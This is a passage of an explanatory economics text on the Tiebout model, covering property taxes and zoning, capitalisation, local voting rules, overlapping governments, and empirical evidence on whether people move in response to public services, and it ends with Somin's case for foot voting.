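The chapter's result requires many households of each type, with only a small fraction of each type in any one town. If every household is different, competing developers can only approximate the efficient result, and the chapter leaves how close they come as an empirical question. Stiglitz adds that towns are seldom perfect substitutes. Just as a restaurant has some customers who would not readily go elsewhere, each town has some residents who would not readily move. There may also be too many or too few towns, and too little variety among them.

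The level of services depends on who controls the town. Stiglitz finds that a town run by landlords may choose the wrong services, or the wrong amount of them, and supply them inefficiently. Renters have no incentive to keep costs down, because a better-run town attracts more people, which raises rents and passes the benefit to landlords. Renters might even prefer a local nuisance if it keeps rents low enough.

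### A small house in a rich town

All the proofs so far assume the town can charge each household what it costs to serve. When every household costs the same, the simplest way to do this is a head tax, an equal charge on each. Most American towns instead rely on a property tax, which rises with the value of the house, so a household can pay less than it costs to serve by buying a cheaper house.

Suppose nine families live in houses worth $600,000 each, and their school costs the town $12,000 per household. A 2 per cent property tax pays for it. A tenth family then buys a house worth $200,000. The town now needs $120,000 and has $5.6 million of property to tax, so the rate rises to 2.14 per cent. The tenth family pays about $4,300, and each of the other nine pays about $860 more than before. If the tenth family values the school at only $5,000, it still gains by moving in, although serving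 it costs $12,000. If the town had instead charged each household a head tax of $12,000, the family would have chosen a town with a cheaper school.

The property tax also affects families already in the right town. Anyone who adds a room pays more tax but gets no more schooling, so people buy less housing than they would without the tax.

Bruce Hamilton proposed a remedy in 1975, which Zidar explains in his lectures. The town can use zoning to set a minimum house value, for example $600,000. Nobody can then buy a cheaper house there to avoid the tax, and nobody wants a more expensive one, because they would pay more tax for the same services. Every house is therefore worth $600,000 and every household pays $12,000, so the property tax works like a head tax.

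A minimum house value makes it harder to have enough towns, because everyone in a town must want the same housing as well as the same services. With three levels of school spending and four sizes of house, people need twelve towns, compared with three under a head tax. The minimum also shuts out families who cannot afford it, including some who would gladly pay $12,000 for the school.

### How much the property tax costs

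Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, estimated how much of the gain from sorting remains when towns fund services with a property tax. They built a computer model of a metropolitan area whose households differ in income and in how much they care about a local service such as schools. Households first buy a house of whatever size they like in one of several towns, then vote on the town's property tax, and the town spends the revenue equally on all its households. They chose realistic values for the model's parameters and compared the result with a single jurisdiction covering the whole area, with one property tax and the same service for everyone.

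In the model's best case for sorting, a planner sets head taxes and households sort themselves efficiently. The average gain over a single jurisdiction is then worth 2.67 per cent of mean household income, or about $2,100 per household each year in an area with a mean income of $80,000.

With property taxes, households still sort by income and taste, and towns still offer different levels of service, but on average people are slightly worse off than in the single jurisdiction. In the model, this loss could come from three effects: the tax discourages housing, majority voting sets the wrong tax rate, and poorer households move to rich towns and buy small houses.

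To separate the causes, Calabrese and colleagues placed every household in the town where it would have lived under head taxes, and let the towns vote on property taxes as before. This removed only the last cause but restored 80 per cent of the potential gain, so the main damage comes from where people choose to live. The result surprised them because people with small houses also pay less than their share in a single jurisdiction. But towns that attract rich families spend heavily, so each household that moves in without paying its full cost causes more waste there.

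Dividing the area into more towns, even 100, does not help. More towns give households a closer match to their tastes, but also more rich towns where they can buy a small house. Sorting produces gains again when the model makes it difficult to build more housing in the suburbs, because newcomers then drive up house prices so quickly that a small house in a rich town is no longer cheap.

In 1974 David Bradford and Wallace Oates calculated that making school spending uniform would cause a substantial loss, but they assumed that separate towns provide schools efficiently. Calabrese and colleagues got almost the same figure when they repeated that calculation in their own model. The two studies reach similar conclusions about how much people's wants differ, but not about whether towns that rely on property taxes can satisfy them.

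Some of the model's assumptions favour sorting. The service costs the same per household in a town of any size, so it meets Bewley's condition that services be essentially private goods, and small towns have no cost disadvantage. The model also leaves out commuting, so where people live doesn't affect their journey to work. Adding economies of scale or commuting would favour the single jurisdiction. Voters in the model treat house sizes and prices as fixed when they choose a tax rate, and the loss from sorting is larger under other common assumptions about timing.

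Other omissions bias the model against sorting. It leaves out savings that towns might make because they compete for residents. Calabrese and colleagues reply that a single jurisdiction could also fund separate local providers equally and have them compete. The model also holds town boundaries fixed, so no new towns can form.

The model's most important omission is zoning, because its households can buy as little housing as they like. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, argues that zoning keeps real towns from overcrowding, and that economists who stress free riding on rich neighbours have neglected it. The model's results support this argument, since sorting became beneficial again once small houses in rich suburbs became expensive, and a minimum house value would have a similar effect. How much of the 2.67 per cent real towns can recover therefore depends largely on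 how closely their zoning resembles Hamilton's.

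## Does sorting remove politics from local government?

In his article, Tiebout does not explain who chose each town's package of taxes and services. Helsley (2003), in *Urban Political Economics*, notes that economists have read the model as an attempt to do without local politics. With enough towns, every voter can find one that already does what he wants, so he does not need to win an election. The economists who later formalized the idea had to put politics back in, because the people who end up in the same town still disagree.

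In the standard version of these models, households differ in income and each town sets its property tax and spending by majority vote. Richer households gather in the towns that spend more, and the median voter in each town is the resident with the middle income. Sorting narrows the disagreement within each town, but residents still settle it by voting. Voters may also consider who will move in response to a tax change. Helsley reports that Dennis Epple and two colleagues compared such models with the policies of towns around Boston. The towns' choices fit voters who expect a new tax to change the town's population and house prices better than voters who ignore these effects.

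### Land cannot leave

If elections work badly, officials have less reason to do what residents want and may spend tax money on themselves and their friends. Epple and Zelenitz (1981), in *The Roles of Jurisdictional Competition and of Collective Choice Institutions*, argued that competition among towns is not enough to stop this, even when there are many towns and residents are free to leave. According to Penn (2004), in *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, their reason is that land cannot move, so governments can take some of the rent it earns.

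In a hypothetical town, every house is alike and all the land is in use. Given what similar towns offer, a newcomer will pay up to $30,000 a year for the house and the tax together. The town taxes each household $10,000 a year and spends it well, which leaves $20,000 a year for the house. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a buyer will pay $400,000 for the house, because that sum would earn $20,000 a year in a bank. The officials then raise the tax by $2,000 a year and spend the extra money on things that residents do not value.

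| | Before the wasteful tax | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Most a newcomer will pay each year | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly tax | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Left for the house each year | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Price of the house | $400,000 | $360,000 |

The town does not empty, because a family that arrives after the change pays more tax but less for its house, and is as well off as it would be anywhere else. The loss falls on whoever owned the house when the tax went up. She can stay and pay an extra $2,000 a year indefinitely, which is equivalent to losing $40,000 today, or sell the house for $40,000 less. Even though moving is free in this example, she cannot avoid the loss by moving. Economists call this effect of local taxes and services on house and land prices capitalisation.

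The officials cannot take everything. Suppose such a house costs $250,000 to build, so the land was originally worth $150,000. An extra tax of $7,500 a year would reduce the land's value to zero. With any higher tax, a house would be worth less than it costs to build, so owners would stop replacing old houses and the town would shrink. Competition therefore protects the value of buildings, at least in the long run, but not the value of land.

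It also protects tenants. A tenant's total cost stays at $30,000, because his landlord has to lower the rent when the tax rises. The residents in Tiebout's model, who live on dividends and can move anywhere, would be safe from greedy officials as long as they rented.

Officials who want to exploit landowners still have a reason to provide good services. If a new park costs $300 a year per household and is worth $500 a year to each, newcomers will pay $500 a year more to live there. Officials can then tax away the full $500, spend $300 on the park and keep $200. The economist David Friedman made this point in an email that Bryan Caplan published in his blog post *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, writing that smart rulers will supply an efficient set of services and pocket the land value. Sorting could then give people the services they want without limiting what officials take.

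### What Oates found in New Jersey

This argument depends on buyers noticing local taxes and services. Tiebout assumed that they do, and Oates (1969) was the first to test this assumption systematically, in *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*. He compared 53 towns in north-eastern New Jersey, using school spending per pupil as a measure of local services. After allowing for ease of travel to New York City, housing quality and the character of the neighbourhood, he found that house values were lower where property tax rates were higher, and higher where towns spent more on each pupil.

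The result supports Tiebout's claim that people shop for towns, since buyers would not pay extra for school spending they knew nothing about. It supports Epple and Zelenitz equally, because it means owners bear the cost of a bad local budget when they sell. The result does not show that the towns were spending the right amount. If developers could easily build more towns with good schools and low taxes, the extra supply would lower prices there, so a lasting premium suggests that such towns are scarce.

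### Can owners protect themselves by voting?

Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, argued that capitalisation gives local governments monopoly power over landowners, who either pay a tax directly or accept a lower sale price. Voting is then the only real check on officials, and he thinks it works imperfectly. Powell (2004), in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government*, extended the argument from the property tax to most other taxes on property owners.

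Writing on Econlib, Caplan sees a deeper problem in mayors' incentives. A business owner who finds a cheaper way to make the same product keeps all the savings, but a mayor who finds a cheaper way to run the town keeps none. Caplan compares competition between towns to an exam that doesn't count towards the grade, which many students take but few try hard on. Tiebout expected an expensive manager to lose his job, but voters or their representatives would have to dismiss him, and Caplan doubts that they would. In Tiebout's model, a mayor who replaced overpaid school gym coaches would attract residents and investment. Caplan expects that a real mayor who tried this would be thrown out of office.

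He concedes that reputation may help, since a town known for avoiding waste should find it easier to attract people and capital. But officials have most to gain from breaking their promises after people have built houses there, so the town needs some way to hold them to those promises.

The main reply to Caplan is that capitalisation gives owners a strong reason to vote against bad policies, because they cannot escape the loss by leaving. Fischel calls such people "homevoters". In the example, a tax increase of $2,000 costs each owner $40,000 at once, which is reason enough to follow the town budget. Capitalisation also makes owners care about what happens after they leave. Suppose a drainage scheme costs each household $5,000 now and saves it $400 a year afterwards. At 5 per cent, the savings are worth $8,000, and house prices rise by that amount. An owner who plans to sell next year still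 gains $3,000 by voting for the scheme. A tenant with the same plans gains nothing, because his rent rises by the $400 he saves.

Helsley sets out the mathematics behind this reply. If there are many towns and moving is free, the level of services that maximises the total value of property in a town also satisfies Samuelson's rule. The reasoning is the same as for the developer who built the Annas' third streetlight. In the basic model, landlords who live elsewhere own the houses, and serving their interests still produces the right services. But the result is fragile. When people can choose how much housing to build, the result requires a head tax on each house, and Stiglitz's landlords chose badly because their tenants could not easily find an equally good town.

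Much of Caplan's case holds even if the homevoter reply is right, since that reply relies on owners voting rather than moving away. The remaining dispute is over how well local elections work. They should work best in a small suburb where most households own their homes and can follow what the council does. An owner in a large city has the same money at stake but almost no chance of changing the result. Owners also gain when house prices rise for reasons unrelated to good government. For example, they can raise prices by blocking new houses, which harms people who would like to move in.

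### How unstable politics can improve sorting

A town's voting rules also affect who moves in and out. To study this, Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, built a computer model in which simulated citizens move among towns that can use different voting rules. As Miller and Page (2007) describe it in *Complex Adaptive Systems*, each town decides eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether to allow smoking in public places, and each citizen cares about each question to a randomly chosen degree. Every citizen then moves to the town he likes best, the towns decide again, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

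They compared three kinds of voting rule:

- In referendums, the majority decides each question separately.
- In direct competition, parties offer positions on all eleven questions, and the winning party's positions become the town's policy.
- Under proportional representation, the town's policy is a blend of the parties' positions, weighted by their votes.

With a single town, referendums made citizens happiest, followed by direct competition between two parties, proportional representation with several parties, and direct competition among more than two parties. With several towns, the order reversed completely, and referendums did worst.

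To help explain the reversal, suppose a town has three residents. One wants a park, one a library and one a swimming pool. Each gains 3 from the project he wants and loses 2 from each of the others, because he has to help pay for them.

| What the town builds | Park lover | Library lover | Pool lover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park and library | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
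| Library only | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

A single town does worse with competing parties than with referendums. In referendums, every project loses by two votes to one, so the town builds nothing, which gives these three residents the highest total benefit possible. With competing parties, any platform can lose to another. A party that proposes a park and a library beats one that proposes nothing, because two residents gain. A rival then wins by dropping the park, with the support of the library lover and the pool lover. The park lover and the pool lover next vote to build nothing, and the cycle begins again.

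Now suppose there are three such towns. With referendums, none of them builds anything, and nobody has a reason to move. With parties, the towns may be at different points in the cycle, so one has a library, another has a park and a library, and the third has nothing. All three library lovers move to the town with only a library. The park lovers choose the town with a park and a library, and the pool lovers choose the third, where they have nothing to pay for. Each town now contains three people who want the same thing. They vote for it, and everyone gains 3. The parties can no longer win by changing their policies, so the cycle ends.

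In the larger model, towns that used referendums also fixed their policies within a few rounds, and citizens stayed where they were, often among people who wanted different things. Under the other rules, policies changed often, so more people moved. Miller and Page compare this to annealing, in which a metalworker heats a metal to disturb its atoms and then cools it slowly so that they line up better. The more successful voting rules keep changing a town's policies while its residents disagree and let them settle as the residents become more alike. A random shock can have the same effect. In another of their examples, one resident moving for no particular reason is enough to free two towns from a bad arrangement.

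The explanation assumes that people can move easily. A family that moves away because of the library party this year and the park party next year may not think the eventual match was worth two moves. The comparison leaves out this burden because it measures only how happy citizens are at the end.

Seagren (2015), in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model*, rebuilt the model and reproduced its results. When he varied the citizens' preferences, the results for a single town barely changed, but the results for several towns changed more. An earlier draft, *A model-to-model analysis of Tiebout competition and local politics*, also tested other voting rules and found little evidence that any of them made voters more satisfied. The advantage of referendums in a single town is therefore well established within the model, but the reversal with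 several towns may depend on the kind of disagreement among citizens.

### Who draws the boundaries?

Residents sometimes vote on municipal boundaries. In Los Angeles County, the number of municipalities rose from 45 in 1954 to 88 in 1991, and affluent suburbs often became separate towns to lower their property taxes. In Penn's computer model of this process, a hundred households with different incomes begin in one city. The computer proposes a line that would split the city in two, and residents vote on it. If the split goes ahead, two households can swap homes across the new border whenever both gain. This continues until no further proposal can pass.

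In Penn's simulations, the splits almost always lowered the total well-being of the hundred households and could leave a majority worse off. People who vote to leave do not have to consider the taxes that their former neighbours will lose. Her model has no housing market, and households can move only by swapping with another household, so it shows how this harm can arise but not how large it is in practice.

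### Several governments in one place

Tiebout imagined towns that were each the only local government for their residents. An American household usually lives under several at once, such as a city, a county and a school district. Berry reports that special-purpose districts, which provide a single service such as parks or libraries, have become the most common and fastest-growing kind of local government in the United States.

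Local governments that cover the same area share a tax base, so each has less reason to avoid damaging it. Suppose five of them each levy a 0.4 per cent tax on property worth $1 billion. One of them, a park district, adds a wasteful tax that lowers property values by 1 per cent, or $10 million. The five existing taxes together now raise $200,000 less, but the park district bears only $40,000 of that. A single government levying all five taxes would bear the whole loss. Residents also cannot easily punish the park district by moving away, because they may have to leave a school district they like.

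Berry (2008), in *Piling on*, compares this to overfishing, where each boat takes too much because all the boats share the loss when the stock shrinks. He found that American counties with more overlapping governments had larger local public sectors, and he put the effect at roughly 10 per cent of local revenue. His 2007 working paper had given a range of 5 to 25 per cent. These figures measure revenue, and some of the extra money may pay for services residents want. Even so, Tiebout's model gives no reason to expect more governments to make the public sector bigger.

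In *Imperfect Union*, Berry found that counties with strong party organisations largely avoid the problem. A party that holds offices in several of these governments can coordinate their taxes, something a single district has little reason to do.

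## Do people move because of public policy?

The simulated citizens in Kollman, Miller and Page's model move whenever another town's policies suit them better. Real households usually consider several things. A couple with small children might leave Ohio because one of them has found a job near Boston, then pick a particular suburb for its schools. The schools would affect where the couple settled, but not their decision to leave Ohio. Their new neighbours may not care about schools and may have chosen the suburb for its short drive to work.

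Tiebout's account contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people respond to local goods, so a place gains residents when its schools or air improve. The second is that moving groups people with others who want the same services. The third is that public policy is a main reason for moving; in the model, it is the only reason. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. There is much less evidence for the second, and surveys of movers mostly contradict the third.

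### Factories and neighbourhoods in California

Oates tested Tiebout's idea indirectly, through house prices. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, looked directly at whether people move. They studied air free of factory emissions, a local good that varies from one street to the next. American law requires plants that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals to report what they release, and these reports have been public since 1989.

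Earlier researchers had compared census tracts, the small areas for which the Census Bureau publishes figures, and had mostly found little response to nearby waste sites. But officials redraw tracts between censuses and try to put similar people in each one. In California some tracts cover less than a tenth of a square mile and others more than a thousand, so a change close to a factory may not show up in a large tract's average. Banzhaf and Walsh instead laid a regular grid over the state's urban areas and drew a circle half a mile across at each point. This gave them 25,166 neighbourhoods, with an average of 772 residents in 1990.

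About a tenth of the circles were exposed to toxic emissions at the start of the 1990s. Over the decade, 4 per cent of all circles stopped being exposed and 1 per cent became newly exposed. Banzhaf and Walsh compared population growth in these circles with growth elsewhere, allowing for differences in income, race, housing and crime. Their strictest version compared circles within the same zip code, whose residents can reach much the same jobs.

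| The circle's exposure | Effect on population, counting each circle equally | Effect on population, weighting circles by residents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed in 1990 | 10 to 16% lower | 3 to 5% lower |
| Newly exposed by 2000 | 5 to 9% lower | Close to zero |
| No longer exposed by 2000 | 5 to 7% higher | About 3% higher |

These are relative changes. Most neighbourhoods in urban California were growing, and the exposed ones fell behind.

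The two columns differ so much because a thinly populated circle can lose a large share of its people when a few households leave. Suppose one circle of 100 people shrinks by 15 per cent and another of 1,900 shrinks by 3 per cent. The average fall is 9 per cent if each circle counts equally, but only 72 of the 2,000 residents, or 3.6 per cent, have left. The first column shows what happens to places near factories, and the second comes closer to measuring how strongly people react.

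The result for exposure that already existed in 1990 is the most convincing, because later population changes cannot have caused that exposure. Openings and closures are harder to interpret, since a firm might close a plant because it expects the neighbourhood to change. Still, the pattern held in many checks, including larger circles, counts of households instead of people, and separate analyses of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

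Banzhaf and Walsh's study covers only part of what Tiebout had in mind. The communities it compares are circles on a map, which have no council and levy no tax. A family can get away from a factory by moving half a mile within the same town, where it will pay the same taxes and may use the same school. The study therefore provides good evidence that people respond to local conditions, but very little about whether they choose between governments.

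### Who goes to the cleaner places

Banzhaf and Walsh also found that average household income grew by roughly $2,000 to $3,000 less over the decade in circles exposed in 1990. Most of this gap disappeared when they weighted circles by population. These averages cannot show whether richer people left or poorer people arrived, or where anyone went.

*Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases*, by De Silva, Schiller and colleagues, uses American tax records of moves between counties from 2010 to 2014. For each pair of counties, the researchers divided the average income of the households that moved from one to the other by the average income of those that stayed. Movers' incomes were on average 28 per cent below those of stayers. But movers who went to counties with less fine-particle pollution, or with fewer plants reporting toxic chemicals, were richer than those who went to dirtier ones. The result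 held when the researchers isolated changes in pollution that followed from a county's legal status under the Clean Air Act.

People in these records do end up grouped, but by income. In the study's theory, everyone likes clean air, and richer households outbid the rest for homes where the air is clean. A poor family in a polluted county may want clean air as much as anyone. In the villages of Annas, Bens and Claras, by contrast, each group got the amount of light it wanted.

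### Moving became cheaper and places grew alike

If people chose where to live mainly by their taste in public services, American communities should have become less alike as moving got cheaper. The earlier example of two towns and a hundred people illustrates this prediction. It follows a model in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2001), which tests the prediction against about 150 years of American data.

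Moving became easier over the twentieth century. In 1900 there was about one car for every 10,000 Americans, and a century later there was nearly one for every two. The inflation-adjusted price of shipping household goods fell by more than 60 per cent between 1936 and 1995. In 1915 a three-minute phone call from New York to San Francisco cost the equivalent of $314, which made it expensive to keep in touch with family after moving away. Americans also moved further. The share who had lived in a different county five years earlier rose from 11 per cent in 1940 to 19 per cent in 1990.

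Yet Rhode and Strumpf found that counties grew more alike. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of school spending per resident fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. A dissimilarity index for presidential elections fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. The index is 0 if every county splits its vote in the same proportions and 1 if every county votes unanimously for one party or another. Counties also became more similar in religion and home ownership, and the share of black Americans living in counties with a black majority dropped from 48 per cent in 1890 to 9 per cent in 1990.

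A county may be too large to count as one of Tiebout's communities, so Rhode and Strumpf looked at towns as well. By the same measure, school taxes in a national sample of municipalities differed only about a third as much in 1992 as in 1880. Rhode and Strumpf also studied all 92 municipalities around Boston, an area that economists often treat as a model case of sorting. People there became more separated only by race. This separation was between the city and its suburbs, and they think discrimination explains it better than public services do. Incomes remained mixed too. Nationally, more than four fifths of the inequality in family income in 1989 was within municipalities rather than between them.

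Part of this convergence came from state and federal governments taking on a larger role in public services, which would have narrowed the gaps in school spending even if every family had sorted perfectly. Rhode and Strumpf answer that central provision makes sorting less worthwhile, but that it cannot explain why people who were already separated became mixed. Their answer works for religion and voting, which describe the residents themselves, but less well for spending. They also have to infer what people want from traits such as age and religion, which are rough guides. A few measures also crept back up in the later twentieth century. Around Boston, for example, the separation of foreign-born residents rose after the Second World War and returned to its 1855–1875 level.

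### How both findings can be true

Rhode and Strumpf argue that other motives have outweighed local services in people's decisions about where to live, not that local services have no influence.

Suppose Northtown and Southtown have 1,000 residents each. In Northtown, 800 people want well-funded schools and 200 want low taxes, while in Southtown the numbers are reversed. Over ten years, three in ten residents of each town, whatever their tastes, get a job offer in the other town. If they all accept and move, the share of Northtown's residents who want well-funded schools falls from 80 to 62 per cent.

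Now suppose that, among people whose new job would take them to the town whose public services suit them less, one in ten turns the job down for that reason.

| | Want well-funded schools in Northtown | Want well-funded schools in Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% |
| After ten years, if services sway nobody | 62% | 38% |
| After ten years, if services sway one in ten | 64.4% | 35.6% |

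Comparing the last two rows, as Banzhaf and Walsh in effect did with factories, shows that services matter, because Northtown has kept 24 people it would otherwise have lost. Comparing the first row with the last, as Rhode and Strumpf did, shows that the towns have become much more alike. Cheaper travel makes the towns even more alike if it mainly helps people follow jobs.

The two studies also differ in scale. A household may choose a region for work and a neighbourhood for its surroundings, and Banzhaf and Walsh compared neighbourhoods. But scale cannot fully explain their different results, because sorting by taste did not increase around Boston either. Rhode and Strumpf add that much of today's separation is between neighbourhoods of the same municipality, which receive roughly the same services. People there must be sorting for reasons other than services, such as house prices or the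 kind of neighbours they want.

### Why Americans move, and how often

Surveys of movers give the most direct evidence of why people move. In a long-running national housing survey that Rhode and Strumpf cite, only 5 per cent of households that had moved in the previous year gave public services, including schools, as their main reason. About half named work, family or friends. The answers were similar for moves within a metropolitan area, where a household can often change towns without changing jobs.

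Asking people for their main reason for moving understates the influence of services. The couple who left Ohio would answer "a new job", although they chose their suburb for its schools. Fischel's defence of Tiebout relies on people like them, who are moving anyway and can compare towns with little extra effort. The 5 per cent figure is fair evidence of whether policy causes people to move, but poor evidence of whether it affects where they go.

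Recent surveys give a similar picture. FloorDaily's *Proximity to Family Was Top Reason for Relocation in 2025* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of the 2025 moves tracked by the removal company United Van Lines were to be closer to family and 26 per cent were for a job. Retirement accounted for about 14 per cent and a change of lifestyle for about 10 per cent. One company's figures may not represent everyone who moves, particularly people who move without a removal company.

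Americans are moving less overall. Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies found that 11.2 per cent of American households moved in 2024, the lowest rate in the survey's nearly twenty-year history, according to Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026). The share of individuals who moved fell from 13.7 per cent in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2024, according to Census figures reported in MPA's *Americans faced higher housing costs as fewer moved or married in 2024*.

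MBA Newslink's *State of the Nation's Housing* reports that Harvard researchers attribute the low rate of moving mainly to homeowners who do not want to give up a cheap mortgage, and that moves between states have fallen too. If an owner who owes $300,000 at 3 per cent has to borrow the same amount at 6.5 per cent to buy elsewhere, they pay an extra $10,500 of interest in the first year. Few towns offer services so much better than their neighbours' that they would justify this expense.

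It is too early to say that the decline in moving has ended, because the figures for 2025 conflict. Harvard's early data showed little change, but CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019* reports that a different Census survey recorded 12.3 million household moves, 12.1 per cent more than a year earlier and the most since 2019. New relationships and new households produced the largest increase. The sources also differ on the number of moves, since Harvard had counted 14.8 million in 2024. CRE Daily's *US Housing Mobility Hits Record Lows as Americans Stay Put* reports that 21.7 per cent of respondents to the New York Federal Reserve's 2026 survey thought they would move within three years, the lowest share since the question began in 2014.

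These rates suggest that sorting would be slow. Rhode and Strumpf calculate that if two equal groups began evenly mixed across two regions, and 4 per cent of the population moved each year to join their own group, the groups would be completely separate in twelve and a half years. If 11.2 per cent of households move each year, and 5 per cent of those move mainly for public services, only about one household in 180 moves for that reason each year. At that rate, separating the groups would take almost ninety years, even if people who moved for jobs or marriage did not mix them again.

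### Do people move for politics?

Rhode and Strumpf's election figures stop in 1988, when counties were voting more alike than they had a century earlier. Lopsided results have since become more common in American counties, but this does not establish that Democrats and Republicans are moving apart, though many people infer that it does. If one in ten voters in an evenly divided county switches from one party to the other, the result becomes 60 to 40 even if nobody moves. Even when movers do make places more partisan, they may not have moved for political reasons. Young graduates who move to a city for work, for example, can also change how it votes.

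Surveys of movers are a poor guide to whether public policy makes people move. The Census Bureau offers 20 reasons for moving, grouped under housing, family, employment and other (*Why People Move*, 2023). A couple who left a state mainly because of its new abortion law would have to come under "other". If the law only led them to rule out some states while looking for work, they would count as having moved for a job. Welfare benefits and taxes on high incomes may likewise attract or repel particular groups without appearing as anyone's main reason. To detect such effects, researchers have to compare arrivals and departures before and after a change with those in places where nothing changed, as Banzhaf and Walsh did.

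### How much do movers know?

People can respond to a local tax or service only if they know something about it. By the early 1990s, interviews had shown that many people knew little about their local government. Other research suggested that regions with many small governments supplied services more efficiently than regions with a few large ones, but it was hard to see how uninformed residents could be keeping those governments efficient.

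Teske, Schneider and colleagues (1993), in *Establishing The Micro Foundations of a Macro Theory*, proposed that a few informed people are enough to make local governments compete. Most shoppers never compare the price of milk, but a supermarket that overcharges will lose those who do, and it cannot charge the others more because everyone pays the same price. Suppose that 60 houses are sold in a town each year and 15 of the buyers check the taxes and the schools. If the council wastes money, those 15 will look elsewhere. The council sets one tax rate for everybody, so keeping it low enough to attract them also protects the 45 who never checked. The same reasoning explains how Oates could find local taxes reflected in house prices when many owners did not know the rate.

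Teske and colleagues surveyed more than 500 households to see how accurately homeowners on Long Island, near New York, knew whether their school district spent and taxed more than others. In *The Empirical Evidence for Citizen Information and a Local Market* (Lowery, Lyons and colleagues, 1995), critics argued that education is an unusual service, particularly on Long Island, and that the homeowners did not know enough to create a competitive market. Teske and his co-authors replied in the same paper that education is important in local politics throughout the United States.

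Parents ask about schools before they buy a house, but hardly anyone asks about the drains. Competition for informed movers should therefore improve schools more than the services that newcomers ignore. It may also favour informed people over everyone else. A council that wants to attract families with children has little reason to spend more on a day centre for the elderly, even if its older residents would value one highly.

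*The Microfoundations of the Tiebout Model* argues that residents can find a place with the services they want without knowing the facts that interviewers test them on, because they can use rules of thumb and indirect signs. For example, a buyer who doesn't know what a district spends per pupil can ask colleagues where they send their children. But such signs can mislead. Schools may have a good reputation because their pupils come from educated families, and buyers who rely on that reputation reward the town for its residents rather than for how well it runs its schools.

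A recent change in Texas suggests how much people overlook about their taxes. Since 2019 the state has required ballots on school bonds (loans that districts repay from property taxes) to include the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment* (2026) compares these votes with votes on other municipal bonds, which did not carry the warning, and finds that the warning reduced the share of school bonds that passed by about 9 percentage points. It would have told voters nothing new if they already knew how districts repay bonds, although its capital letters may have put some of them off anyway. The effect came from November elections, when less-informed voters may be more easily swayed by ballot wording. A household about to buy a house has more reason than those voters to find out what the tax will be, because it will receive the bill.

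## Is choosing where to live a better choice than voting?

A Texan who votes on a school bond has almost no chance of changing the result, however carefully he reads the ballot, but a family that turns down a house because of the school tax decides for itself whether to live under that tax. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, bases his case for "foot voting" on this difference. The term covers any choice of rules that people make by moving, whether to another town, another country or a private planned community. Tiebout saw moving as a way to get the right amount of public services, whereas Somin sees it as a form of political freedom, which he defines as people's ability to choose the government they live under.

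Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, argues that choosing where to live offers more political freedom than voting. He reasons that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voting gives citizens very little control over their government and very little reason to learn about it. People who choose where to live nearly always get what they chose, so they have both control and a reason to learn about their options. He concludes that countries should leave more decisions to states, towns and private communities.

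### What one vote is worth

Somin puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. He argues that someone with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding which religion to practise would not have religious freedom, and that the same reasoning applies to choosing a government. He still values elections because they give leaders a reason to avoid obvious disasters such as mass famine, which no modern democracy has had on its territory.

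The low odds also explain why voters know so little. Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off under one of two candidates. At odds of 1 in 60 million, voting for the right one is worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her, so she has no financial reason to study their programmes. Economists call this rational ignorance. In a 2006 poll that Somin cites, only 42 per cent of Americans could name the three branches of the federal government. Just after the House of Representatives passed a "cap and trade" bill to limit global warming in 2009, only 24 per cent knew that it dealt with the environment. People who do follow politics often resemble sports fans, who enjoy supporting a side and dismiss evidence against it.

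Somin says the same reasoning applies to voters who care about other people, but the arithmetic is different for them. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 330 million Americans $100 better off, for a total of $33 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of causing that is worth $550. If ten hours of reading raised a voter's chance of picking the better candidate from 50 to 60 per cent, the reading would be worth about $110 to the country, or $11 an hour. She might do more good by volunteering, but her reading is not a waste of time. Somin's premise holds best for voters who think only of themselves, although polls show that most people stay ignorant whatever their motives.

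### What a mover has reason to learn

Somin says most people spend more time researching a new television than deciding how to vote, because they will certainly get the television they pick. He repeats the comparison in an essay excerpted in *NYU Democracy Project Article on How to "Strengthen Democracy"* (Reason, 2026).

His main historical evidence is the movement of about a million black Americans out of the South between 1880 and 1920. Most had little schooling, and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant, yet they learned that conditions were better in the North and West. They also needed to know less than a voter does, because someone choosing between two states has to know which is the better place to live, but not whether its governor is responsible for that.

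The migrants were comparing places that differed enormously in how they treated black people. A family choosing between two suburbs has much less to gain from studying their policies, and researchers interviewing residents have found that many know little about their local government. Much of a family's research is also about the house and the commute. A decisive choice gives people a reason to learn about whatever matters most to them, which may not be public policy.

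### What a move decides

Suppose a nurse prefers the next state's taxes but her own state's schools, and her mother lives nearby. To get those taxes, she would have to give up the schools and move away from her mother. An election also forces people to choose a package, since a vote for a governor covers everything the governor will do. But she can vote without moving away from her mother, and a referendum would let her vote on a single question.

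Most people move for work, family or housing, as the surveys of movers showed. Somin replies that taxes and regulation affect where the jobs are, so a person who moves for a job may be responding to policy indirectly. Voters, too, often care most about the economy. He argues only that researchers should not assume that none of these moves is a political choice. He points to New Hampshire, a state with low taxes and light regulation, where 57 per cent of residents came from other states. That figure does not show why they came, though, and some may have wanted a cheaper house within reach of Boston.

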